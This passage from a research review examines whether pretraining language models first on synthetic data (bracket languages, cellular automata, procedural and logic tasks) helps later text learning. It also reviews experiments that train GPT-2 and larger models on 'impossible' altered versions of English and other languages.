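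In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on short algorithmic tasks. In *Set*, the model rewrites a sequence with duplicate tokens removed, so `1 2 2` becomes `1 2`. *Sort* puts the tokens in ascending order, and *Union* combines two sequences and removes duplicates. The loss is computed only on the output because the input is random.

*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (Mita, Someya and colleagues, 2026) adds features from linguistic theory to bracket sequences. Its generator builds abstract sentence structures with phrases, subject-verb agreement, and elements that move to the front of a clause, then leaves out the words. A simplified version, MP-Struct Core, puts a marker next to each important bracket. The markers make it easier to find a closing bracket's partner, which is ambiguous in k-Shuffle Dyck when several opening brackets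 of the same type could match.

Logical derivations provide longer chains of dependencies. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, collected 247 inference rules and applied them backward from a conclusion. For example, the generator can start from "Q or P" and choose the premises "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F", which together imply it. It can then derive each premise from others in the same way. The model receives the premises, the conclusion and the steps so far, and predicts the next step. The generator also copies each derivation with different symbols so that the model cannot rely on particular letters.

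Some researchers generate training data with random neural networks instead of designing a task. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, which makes the output partly predictable. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) generates each sequence with one network picked from a collection of random recurrent networks, repeatedly sampling a token and feeding it back in. The sequences look like noise but have structure over time, and they are meant to help models cope with noise in the text they train on later.

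*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator too. One transformer writes short programs, and a second learns to predict their output. The first gets a reward when training on a program's output would move the second model's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. The reward is small for programs whose output the second model already predicts well, because they hardly change its weights, and for random output, because its effects do not accumulate.

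The second model's predictions of text, images and speech improved steadily with more computation, although it had never trained on natural data. Progress was much slower with programs drawn from a fixed random distribution. Cowsik and colleagues did not then train the model on text, so their results do not measure a gain from pre-pretraining.

### Comparing the reported gains

The other studies did measure such gains, but under very different conditions:

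| Study | Parameters | Synthetic tokens | Text tokens | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | 30 million | 1.6 billion | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Mita and colleagues | 1 billion | 16 million | 0.8 billion | Same loss with 31% fewer steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 2.1 million | 0.66 billion | Same loss with 45% less text |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 164 million | 98 billion | Perplexity 6% lower, reached baseline 1.6 times faster |
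| Cheng and colleagues | 254 million | 2.5 billion | 100 billion | Perplexity 1% lower |

A large saving in tokens can correspond to a small improvement in the finished model, because loss falls slowly late in training and even a slight improvement may take thousands of steps. In Hu and colleagues' smaller experiment, saving about 3,600 of 10,000 steps on text corresponded to a final perplexity only 4% lower. The number of text tokens each synthetic token replaces also depends heavily on how much synthetic data is used. The figures from Jiang and colleagues imply that each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of text, mainly because they used so few procedural tokens.

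The reduction in data was largest on C4. The model needed 67% of the original data to reach the same loss on computer code, and 86% on generated math questions.

Mita and colleagues' 31% is for MP-Struct Core, compared with 29% for k-Shuffle Dyck. This difference is too small to show that the markers help, given only three runs per language and a spread of 5 to 7 percentage points. The similar results count against the expressivity hypothesis, because MP-Struct Core worked about as well even though it is not definable in C-RASP. In a closer comparison, MP-Struct Core did better than the same kinds of links interleaved at random. But the markers also enlarge the vocabulary, and Mita and colleagues acknowledge that this could also explain the difference.

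Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between generators. On a corpus of web pages, a model with 1.6 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.82 after first training on cellular automata, 14.36 after k-Dyck and 14.66 with no first phase. First training on C4 text gave 14.69, so it did not help, unlike in Hu and colleagues' experiment. This is possibly because Lee and colleagues discarded the embeddings, which hold much of what a model learns early from text. However, training on cellular automata still gave better results than a text baseline that kept its embeddings and had ten times as many tokens. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

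A model trained first on logical derivations reached an average accuracy of 80% on 17 simple tasks, such as changing word forms and answering questions about a passage, with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the baseline. At the end of training, it scored 87.4%, compared with 80.3% after brackets, 76.8% after procedural tasks and 77.3% with no first phase. Cheng and colleagues kept only the tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, which favors pre-pretraining over the baseline. This doesn't explain why logic did better than brackets, since a task was kept if either model reached 80%. The two models had the same final perplexity, so any advantage of logic is limited to certain skills.

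Such gains have not held up consistently in later experiments. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found none in compute-matched tests, where synthetic data displaces natural text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports mixed results across several European languages.

### Grammar, retrieval or general structure

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to a grammatical bias. In their account, training on brackets biases a model toward hierarchical structure, which makes the grammar of natural language easier to learn. The main evidence is BLiMP scores, but these do not correspond closely to the gains. In Mita and colleagues' experiments, the full version of their generator saved as many steps as k-Shuffle Dyck, yet its BLiMP accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 75.8% for a model with no first phase.

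Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, argue that models learn long-range retrieval from formal languages rather than a grammatical prior. They tested k-Shuffle Dyck with three model sizes and four mixtures of training text. Verbatim retrieval improved in all 12 combinations, and in seven of them the improvement was larger than its variation during the second half of training. Scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, improved in nine combinations, but only one of these gains was larger than its variation over the same period. Benchmark scores rose most on tasks that depend on information earlier in a passage.

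In a comparison of generators, k-Shuffle Dyck, MP-Struct Core and cellular automata each raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by about 1 point, while Set lowered it by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the first three require a model to find a specific earlier position, whereas Set only requires it to know whether a token has already appeared.

One difficulty with this explanation is that k-Shuffle Dyck does not strictly require such a search, because a model can predict its strings as well as possible by counting the open brackets of each type. The copy language does require one, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment it improved verbatim retrieval without improving the loss on text, so better retrieval alone is not enough to improve the loss. Set also worked well for Jiang and colleagues, who used about 2 million synthetic tokens, but failed for Yamaguchi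 and colleagues, who used about a billion. Too much synthetic training can do harm, so the amount may explain this failure better than the task does.

There is also evidence for retrieval inside the models. After training on cellular automata, Lee and colleagues' models had 22 times as many attention heads that attend to earlier occurrences of a repeated pattern as untrained models did. Attending to earlier occurrences is part of what an induction head does. Models also develop induction heads when they train on text, so pre-pretraining may only make these heads develop earlier.

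A broader explanation is that synthetic data gives the layers a generally useful structure. Jiang and colleagues tested whether pre-pretraining helps only by setting the weights to a better scale. When they shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, most of the benefit on small algorithmic tasks disappeared. Forcing attention to concentrate on fewer tokens did not reproduce the benefit either.

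The studies disagree about which layers matter for natural language. When Jiang and colleagues carried over only the feedforward layers, their model needed 42% of the original text to reach the baseline loss on C4, compared with 55% when they carried over the attention layers too. Attention mattered more for pure code. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that on web text, resetting the attention layers after pre-pretraining hurt performance most, while resetting the feedforward layers improved it.

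The different generators may explain this conflict. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with two-layer models, the most useful part of the network depended on the synthetic task. A model that combined attention layers trained on Set with feedforward layers trained on a simple cellular automaton averaged 89% accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, compared with 81% for the best model that used only one of the two sources. Different generators may therefore help for different reasons, and an explanation that fits brackets need not apply to cellular automata or sorting.

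## Whether pre-pretraining gains survive stronger baselines and scale

The meaning of a pre-pretraining gain depends on what the model without synthetic data gets instead. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of text and is considering 50 million tokens of brackets:

| Comparison | With brackets | Without brackets | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 50 million brackets, 1 billion text | 1 billion text | Brackets are better than nothing |
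| Token-matched | 50 million brackets, 1 billion text | 1.05 billion text | Brackets are better than the same number of text tokens |
| Compute-matched | 50 million brackets, about 950 million text | 1 billion text | Brackets deserve a share of a fixed budget |

The original studies mostly added synthetic data to a fixed amount of text, and some also ran token-matched controls. In 2026, several groups tested the gains more strictly or at larger scale.

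### A gain that depended on the starting weights

Stern and colleagues first repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with cellular automata. They trained a 400-million-parameter model on 164 million tokens of automata and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. The automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original experiment. Stern and colleagues had to guess the original model's exact architecture.

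Stern and colleagues then reduced the standard deviation of the randomly initialized token embeddings from 1, the value Lee and colleagues had used, to 0.02, a common default. This improved the model without automata by 9.0%, more than it had gained from the automata, and adding automata no longer made a difference. They did not search again for the best amount of automata data, so another amount might still have helped, but much of the original gain was available without any synthetic data.

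### Added data helps when text is very scarce

In the next experiment, Stern and colleagues trained 336-million-parameter models first on various amounts of automata or k-Shuffle Dyck data, then on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text. They tried three initialization schemes and tuned the training settings separately for each combination.

With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both kinds of synthetic data lowered the loss below that of the best model trained on text alone. The best recipes often used far more synthetic data than text. For example, with 50 million tokens of text, the best amount of automata data was 500 million tokens.

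With 1 billion tokens of text, whether synthetic data helped depended on how the model's weights were initialized. Every method reached its lowest loss under a scheme that sets the scale of each layer's weights from the layer's dimensions, and under that scheme the gain from synthetic data disappeared. Synthetic data still appeared to help under each of the other two schemes.

### Synthetic data on a fixed compute budget

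For the compute-matched tests, Stern and colleagues fixed the total number of arithmetic operations and spent up to 10% of them on synthetic data. The table shows the loss on web text when text was plentiful, in bits per byte:

| First phase | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
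| k-Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| Text from C4, 5% | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |

These differences are small, but losing 5% of the computation would also change the loss only slightly. In the first row, tripling the computation from 1 × 10¹⁸ operations lowers the loss by 5.7%, so loss is roughly proportional to computation to the power −0.054. Training with 5% less computation would therefore raise the loss from 0.9794 to about 0.982. The models that spent 5% of their computation on automata or brackets ended at 0.983, so the synthetic phase improved text prediction no more than leaving that computation unused would have.

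The C4 control did about as well as the baseline. Stern and colleagues trained the control under a single learning-rate schedule because resetting the optimizer between the two kinds of text worsened the final loss. Earlier studies did reset the optimizer, so their text controls may have been weaker than necessary.

An 881-million-parameter model trained for longer, on 50 billion tokens, also gained nothing when automaton or bracket data replaced 0.5 billion tokens of text.

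With only 100 million tokens of text, Stern and colleagues found that repeating the text gave a lower loss than any of the synthetic mixtures, even though synthetic data should help most when the baseline has to repeat text. However, their test involved little repetition because they also tuned model size. The best models had at least 561 million parameters, about three times as many as when text was plentiful, and at that size the compute budget allows only about three passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. Synthetic data might still be worth using for a developer with enough compute for dozens of passes.

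### Forgetting the synthetic data

Stern and colleagues also tested whether models retain what they learn from the synthetic data. These runs used one vocabulary throughout, because replacing it after the synthetic phase would have made retention impossible to measure. The loss on automata, brackets or code fell during the first phase, then began to rise as soon as training on text started. When the same data made up 5% of every batch, the loss on it kept falling until the end. Interleaving the data this way also improved text prediction more than putting the synthetic data first, though the difference was not significant in every case and the team had not tuned these runs.

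Stern and colleagues conclude that training on text gradually overwrites what the model learned first. But a model that never sees brackets again will learn to give them almost no probability, even if its attention heads still work as before. Stern and colleagues reply that this cannot explain why the model forgets code, since most code tokens also occur in web text. Their reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because those tokens are arranged differently in code. Hu and colleagues tested the attention heads more directly by pruning, and found that the heads that mattered for brackets were still useful after training on text.

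### Benchmark gains in models of up to 7 billion parameters

Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with larger models. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four text mixtures, both with and without an initial phase of about 1 billion tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck. The initial phase raised the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and mixture, with a mean gain of 1.6 points among those nine. The gain was no smaller in the larger models, averaging 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion.

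A control phase on additional text changed the average by −0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on model size. Resetting the optimizer may have hurt the control's results, but the extra computation probably still explains little of the gain. In a longer run on Marin, a mixture of mostly web text, doubling the text from 21 to 42 billion tokens raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average by 3.7 points. At that rate, 5% more text would add about 0.3 points, whereas brackets added 1.9 on the same mixture.

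After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter models with a bracket phase were still ahead by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.2 on Marin. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on average over a run of 75.5 billion tokens.

Yamaguchi and colleagues estimate that brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of text, because the Marin model with brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the one without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Subtracting the bracket tokens leaves a saving of about 20 billion. The 0.3-point margin is smaller than the 0.5-point range they found between random seeds in shorter runs. However, the model with brackets was also ahead in the comparison one checkpoint earlier, with 61.3 after 42 billion tokens against 60.8 after 63 billion.

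The effect depended on the pretraining text that followed. Raising the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points, but removing all web text, leaving only code and mathematics, reduced it to 0.2. This drop may be weak evidence about brackets, because the benchmarks use ordinary English and a model trained only on code and mathematics would probably do badly on them anyway. The OLMo3 result is harder to explain, because that mixture is 77% web text, yet the change was −0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and zero at 3 billion.

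### Opposite results from different random seeds

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most of their configurations only once. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* shows that single runs can be misleading, at least for small models. It covers English and five other European languages, with three model sizes, two tokenizers, four bracket languages and three random seeds, for a total of 432 runs with a bracket phase. Each of these runs used about 33 million tokens of brackets and 655 million of text.

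The study measured how many tokens, including brackets, each model needed to reach the final loss of a model trained only on text. The results ranged from 32% fewer tokens to 33% more. In one English setup, three runs that differed only in their seed needed 16% fewer, 17% more and 22% more tokens. This measure exaggerates small differences in loss, but the seed often determined whether brackets helped or hurt.

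The tokenizer mattered too. For the smallest models, the results across seeds were:

| Tokenizer | Gain with all three seeds | Mixed | Loss with all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15 of 24 setups | 8 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 of 24 setups | 14 | 5 |

The study writes each bracket as a number. The Llama tokenizer keeps a number such as 209 whole, while the Gemma tokenizer splits it into three digits, so the two kinds of model train on different sequences. The most reliable choice was k-Dyck with 128 bracket types and the Llama tokenizer, which helped the smallest models in all six languages with every seed. English benefited most consistently, improving with all three seeds in 7 of 8 setups. This supports Hu and colleagues' original finding for small English models.

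Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds for the 3-billion-parameter model on Marin, and the benchmark gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Their batches were 16 times as large, which may make training less sensitive to the seed.

### Grammar or retrieval

More detailed results also count against the grammatical explanation. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no stable improvement on BLiMP in judgments about either word forms or sentence structure. Scores also fluctuated so much during training that, in 6 of the 12 combinations, the effect at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign from the average over the second half of the run. Stern and colleagues found no clear BLiMP gain from added synthetic data at any of their three text budgets, even the two where the added data lowered the loss.

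If k-Shuffle Dyck teaches models to handle crossing dependencies, it should help most in languages where these are common. The multi-language study in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* found no stable relationship of this kind, though six languages are too few to rule out a weak one.

Long-range retrieval, the explanation that Yamaguchi and colleagues favor, has more support. Of the three benchmarks that depend on earlier parts of a passage, two improved in all 12 combinations and the third in 10. The evidence from verbatim retrieval is weaker because this test averages the loss over the whole passage instead of only the repeated list, so a model can also improve its score by predicting ordinary words better.

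Retrieval scores did not always match the benchmark gains either. On OLMo3 at 3 billion parameters, the text control lowered the retrieval loss twice as much as brackets did, but neither changed the benchmark average much. For one of the three Marin seeds, retrieval got slightly worse while the benchmark average rose by 1.9 points. Retrieval fits the results better than grammar does, but these experiments do not show that better retrieval causes the gains.

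### Gains that the loss on text does not show

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether pre-pretraining helps models answer questions that require several dependent steps. They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on a *stack* task, then on web text, and finally on 20,000 questions. In the stack task, the model reads instructions to push symbols onto a stack or pop the top one off, then writes what remains. After `push A, push B, pop, push C`, the stack contains A and C. Training on the stack task was about 1% as long as training on web text.

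The stack phase raised the smaller model's F1 score by 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four steps. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and the correct one. The gain is an average over nine runs, with three seeds for pretraining and three for fine-tuning. The loss on text was about the same as without the stack phase, and slightly worse for the larger model. The gains were mostly on questions where each step needs the previous answer, with no consistent gain on questions that compare or combine separate facts.

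A second version of the task turned the stack into a queue by making "pop" remove the oldest symbol instead of the newest. Models trained on it had a similar loss on text but did worse on the questions than models with no synthetic phase. Both versions used the same input sequences and number of training steps, so extra training alone cannot explain the stack's benefit. The weights' sizes do not fully explain it either. On an easier version of Allen-Zhu's Depo task, shuffling the values within each weight matrix, which keeps their sizes the same, removed much but not all of the advantage.

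Shinnick and colleagues also varied when the stack phase came. It helped most at the start, less when it interrupted training on text, and not at all on average when it came afterward. The early advantage persisted at every later checkpoint they tested.

This seems to conflict with Stern and colleagues' suggestion to interleave synthetic data. But Shinnick and colleagues inserted the stack data in separate blocks and tested multi-step questions, while Stern and colleagues mixed synthetic data into every batch and measured loss. Neither group tested continuous mixing on multi-step questions.

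### How far the studies conflict

| Study | Main measure | Optimizer | Comparison | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | Loss on text | Mainly Muon | Added and compute-matched | 3 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Average of ten benchmarks | AdamW | Added, with a text control | Mostly 1 |
| *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* | Tokens saved at equal loss | AdamW | Added, counting brackets as a cost | 3 |
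| Shinnick and colleagues | Multi-step questions after fine-tuning | Mainly Muon | Added, with a queue control | 3 × 3 |

Many of the results are compatible. Yamaguchi and colleagues do not claim a lower loss on text, and Shinnick and colleagues did not find one, which agrees with the compute-matched results. The gains in small English models could also depend on initialization, since only Stern and colleagues varied it.

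The results conflict most clearly on benchmarks. Stern and colleagues scored their 881-million-parameter models on CORE, a set of 22 tasks that includes six of the ten used by Yamaguchi and colleagues. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the models scored 0.263 with text alone, 0.264 with automata and 0.262 with brackets, and each score varied by about 0.009 between seeds. A gain like the 1.4 points that Yamaguchi and colleagues found at 1 billion parameters would probably have been visible. Differences in the tasks, the optimizer or the initialization may each account for part of the disagreement.

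The most useful next experiment would repeat the 3-billion-parameter runs on Marin, where the benchmark gain was large and consistent across seeds. Researchers would first tune the initialization and optimizer for the text-only model, then train it under one uninterrupted schedule, with extra text to match the computation used for brackets. Three seeds with brackets and three without would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, judging by the original runs.

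If the gain fell from nearly 2 points to about zero, a weak baseline would probably explain the original result. If it stayed near 2 points with no improvement in loss, brackets would be worth the compute they use for abilities that the loss on text does not measure. Fine-tuning the same models on multi-step questions would also show whether brackets give a model the kind of benefit that Shinnick and colleagues found with stacks, even when it is eight times as large as their largest.

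## Impossible languages and controlled word orders as tests of learning bias

In pre-pretraining studies, researchers test which artificial languages prepare a model for English. Researchers also train models on artificial languages to find out which ones the models learn slowly, and whether people could learn those languages at all. The question comes from linguistics. Human languages differ widely, but no known language forms questions by, for example, moving the third word of a sentence to the front.

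Noam Chomsky attributes such gaps to a *universal grammar*, an innate bias that restricts which languages a child can acquire. An *impossible language* has rules outside these limits. According to *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024), the linguist Andrea Moro defines it as one in which a word's position can rigidly determine the dependencies between words.

### The claim and what would refute it

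In a 2023 essay for the New York Times, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, a model's success with English reveals little about human learning, because the model would have learned an impossible language just as easily. As evidence, they linked to a 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural text, such as reversed sentences. The networks still learned to predict with high accuracy whether a verb should be singular or plural.

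A consistent gap between English and a comparable impossible language would refute the claim as worded, provided the two languages have the same lowest achievable loss. Otherwise, even a perfect model could score worse on the impossible one. Showing that models share a human bias would also require showing that they learn poorly only the languages that people cannot learn, and learn well only those that people can.

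### Twelve altered versions of English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on 12 altered versions of English and three control versions. They made each version by applying one rule to every sentence in BabyLM, a corpus designed to resemble the language a child encounters. They then trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version, with five random seeds.

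Some rules shuffle the tokens. One shuffle puts each sentence in its own random order, and another uses a fixed order for each sentence length. *Local* shuffles apply a fixed order within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens, and the *even–odd* shuffle puts every second token first, followed by the rest. Other rules reverse the whole sentence or the part after a randomly placed marker, R.

The last group of rules involves counting. These rules remove the ending of each third-person present-tense verb and put a marker, S for singular or P for plural, further along in the sentence. In *TokenHop* the marker comes four tokens after the verb, and in *WordHop* four words after it. The control language, *NoHop*, puts it right after the verb. The table shows one sentence under three of the changes:

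| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Even–odd shuffle | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reversal | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| WordHop | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so shuffles and reversals can break up words as well as phrases.

After about 500 training steps, the shuffled languages differed clearly in perplexity. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the shuffles fixed by sentence length and then the local shuffles, which had lower perplexity with smaller windows. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs. Removing the position encodings did not change the main findings.

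The markers make up only a small share of the text, so overall perplexity could hide a difference in how well the models learned the counting rules. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the *surprisal* (negative log-probability) of the marker alone. Surprisal was lowest in NoHop and tended to be lower in TokenHop than in WordHop. Counting tokens may be easier for a model than counting words because models, unlike people, process text as tokens.

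They also used activation patching to see how the models choose between S and P. Copying activations from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject made the models predict the plural marker. In all three languages, this worked at the subject's position up to about layer 3, and in later layers at the position just before the marker. The NoHop models reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 steps, sooner than the others. GPT-2 can therefore learn a counting rule, and it uses much the same mechanism as for the natural rule, but it learns more slowly.

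Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who also co-wrote that paper, defended a broad reading of such results in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025), arguing that transformers have "inductive biases that align with human language". They cited Kallini and colleagues' experiments, several later ones, and the 2020 experiment by Mitchell and Bowers, who disagreed.

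### Randomness, complexity and information locality

In November 2025, Bowers and Mitchell replied in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the hard languages are simply more random or more complex. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a shuffle fixed by sentence length has a different arbitrary order for every length, so learning it is like learning many languages at once, which would be hard under any theory. Several other impossible languages were almost as easy as English, including a partly reversed one like the one Bowers and Mitchell used in 2020. They take the models' success on these languages as proof that language models are inadequate models of human learning.

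They are right about the random shuffle, which adds entropy and so raises the lowest achievable loss. Its higher perplexity need not reflect any difficulty in learning. But the other shuffles are reversible. A reversible rule that keeps every sentence the same length leaves the entropy per token unchanged, so a perfect model would do equally well on the original and shuffled text, and any gap must come from what the model failed to learn.

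Complexity does not explain all of these gaps either. The even–odd shuffle is one short rule that applies to sentences of every length, yet GPT-2 still learned it less well than English. Kallini and colleagues suggest that this is because shuffling separates words that help predict each other. In natural language, such words tend to be close together, a property called *information locality*.

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measure. The *m-local entropy* of a language is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that sees only the previous $m-1$ symbols:

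$$H_m=H(\text{next symbol}\mid\text{previous } m-1 \text{ symbols})$$

Suppose a text consists of four-letter blocks. Two coin flips choose two letters, each A or B, and each choice is written twice in the block. One language writes the copies side by side, as in `AABB`, and another alternates them, as in `ABAB`. Both languages use two coin flips per four letters, so a predictor with full memory has an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits per letter in either language.

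A predictor that uses only the previous letter does better on the first language, where the next letter matches the previous one 75% of the time, leaving 0.81 bits of uncertainty. In the second language, neighboring letters are independent, which leaves 1 bit.

Someya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on English text altered by reversible shuffles and reversals. Both architectures did worse as local entropy rose, although the total entropy stayed the same. The same pattern appeared on languages from randomly generated probabilistic automata, which have no phrases for a shuffle to break up, so the effect of locality does not depend on damage to phrase structure.

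Locality also helps explain why reversed English is easy to learn. Reversal keeps neighboring words together, so nearby words remain almost as informative as before. The order of difficulty that Kallini and colleagues found therefore fits locality better than it fits any division into possible and impossible languages.

The locality account, a rival to universal grammar, offers a more general explanation for why people and models have a similar preference. People process words in order with limited memory, which favors languages that keep related words close together. Next-token training may create a similar pressure in GPT-2. But a preference for locality would not by itself explain why people reject a particular kind of rule, such as one based on counting.

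### Counting against constituents

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that the counting experiments do not test the relevant contrast. Grammatical rules often link words that are far apart. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English moves the third word to the front, but in "The dog in the corner will bark" it moves the sixth. The rule depends on *constituents*, the phrases in the sentence's tree. Linguists claim that human languages have many such long-distance rules based on constituents and none based on counting.

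WordHop and NoHop differ in two ways at once. WordHop requires counting, and it also separates the marker from the verb, whereas NoHop keeps them adjacent. GPT-2 might do worse on WordHop only because of the distance. A better control would also move the marker away from the verb, but to a position defined by constituents. Hunter suggests the end of the verb's object, which gives a different result in the last two of these sentences:

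| Four words after the verb | At the end of the verb's object |
|---|---|
| She paint the old wooden fence S | She paint the old wooden fence S |
| She paint the fence without help S | She paint the fence S without help |
| She paint it in two short S hours | She paint it S in two short hours |

This control is not simple to build because linguists disagree about what counts as the object in phrases such as "look up the number". Hunter also proposes the reverse approach, which keeps NoHop and compares it with a language that puts the marker four words after the usual position of an auxiliary verb such as "will".

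Hunter makes no prediction about how models would do on these pairs. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Kallini and Potts (2025) ask which models would show the human asymmetry on them and treat the question as open. The objection therefore stands. Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on English questions show that transformers can prefer a rule based on phrases to one based on word order, but the word-order rule they tested was to move the first auxiliary, which needs no counting.

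### Results in other languages

Kallini and colleagues altered only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences to keep the content equal. Each language had a lower average perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed versions at every checkpoint, except for Italian with each pair of tokens swapped, where the difference was not significant. In some languages, including French and Portuguese, the gaps shrank or lost significance late in training.

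Pooling the languages gave a less clear result. Arabic, Russian and Turkish had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three tokens. A classifier that used perplexity to separate natural languages from altered ones got an F1 score of 0.75. Comparing perplexities across languages gives weaker evidence than comparing them within a single language, because perplexity per token also depends on how a tokenizer divides each language.

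In October 2025, Ziv, Lan and Chemla reported in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* that they could not extend the original result. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and on six altered versions of each, one per rule. The natural version had the lower average perplexity in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give ($p=0.89$). Swapping neighboring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn, but full reversal, or swapping only the first and third tokens of each sentence, failed to produce the expected gap in seven of the nine.

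This count weights negligible and large differences equally, and most of the paired learning curves almost coincided. Swapping two tokens per sentence changes so little that a result near chance is unsurprising. But Ziv and colleagues also tested a shuffle fixed by sentence length, which was clearly harder to learn in the other studies, and found no systematic separation overall.

Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Ziv and colleagues did not gradually raise the learning rate at the start of training, and they used whole words as tokens. Their shuffles therefore kept words intact, while those in the other studies could scatter the pieces of a word and destroy some of the most predictable local patterns. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their choices could have affected the outcome, but argue that a real learning bias should not disappear under a different reasonable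 setup. Under conditions similar to the original study's, Yang and colleagues found the same order of difficulty for English with a smaller corpus.

Results for reversal vary even within English. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained only one GPT-2 small model per language and reported a final loss of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text, a far larger gap than Kallini and colleagues found.

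### Larger models learn altered English

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control:

| Altered language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
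| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle fixed by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even–odd shuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| WordHop | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the original meaning can be recovered, which would explain why the gap for the random shuffle does not close. They see this as support for Chomsky's claim about models. In their account, larger models depend less on grammatical form and more on meaning.

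The largest model learned reversal and counting almost as well as ordinary English, but not the shuffles. For the shuffle fixed by length, the extra loss over normal English fell from 0.66 bits per token in GPT-2 to 0.23 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The loss on normal English also fell, from about 4.5 bits to 1.3, so the extra loss as a share of it rose from 15% to 17%.

These models differ in more than size. The smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than a Llama model with six times as many parameters. More importantly, the Llama and Qwen models had trained on 9 and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on the altered English. A model that knows English can learn a shuffled version by learning the transformation, which is easier than learning a language from nothing. The results show that large pretrained models adapt well to strange rules,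 but testing whether size weakens the initial learning bias would require training the larger models from scratch on each language.

### Languages that differ in one word order

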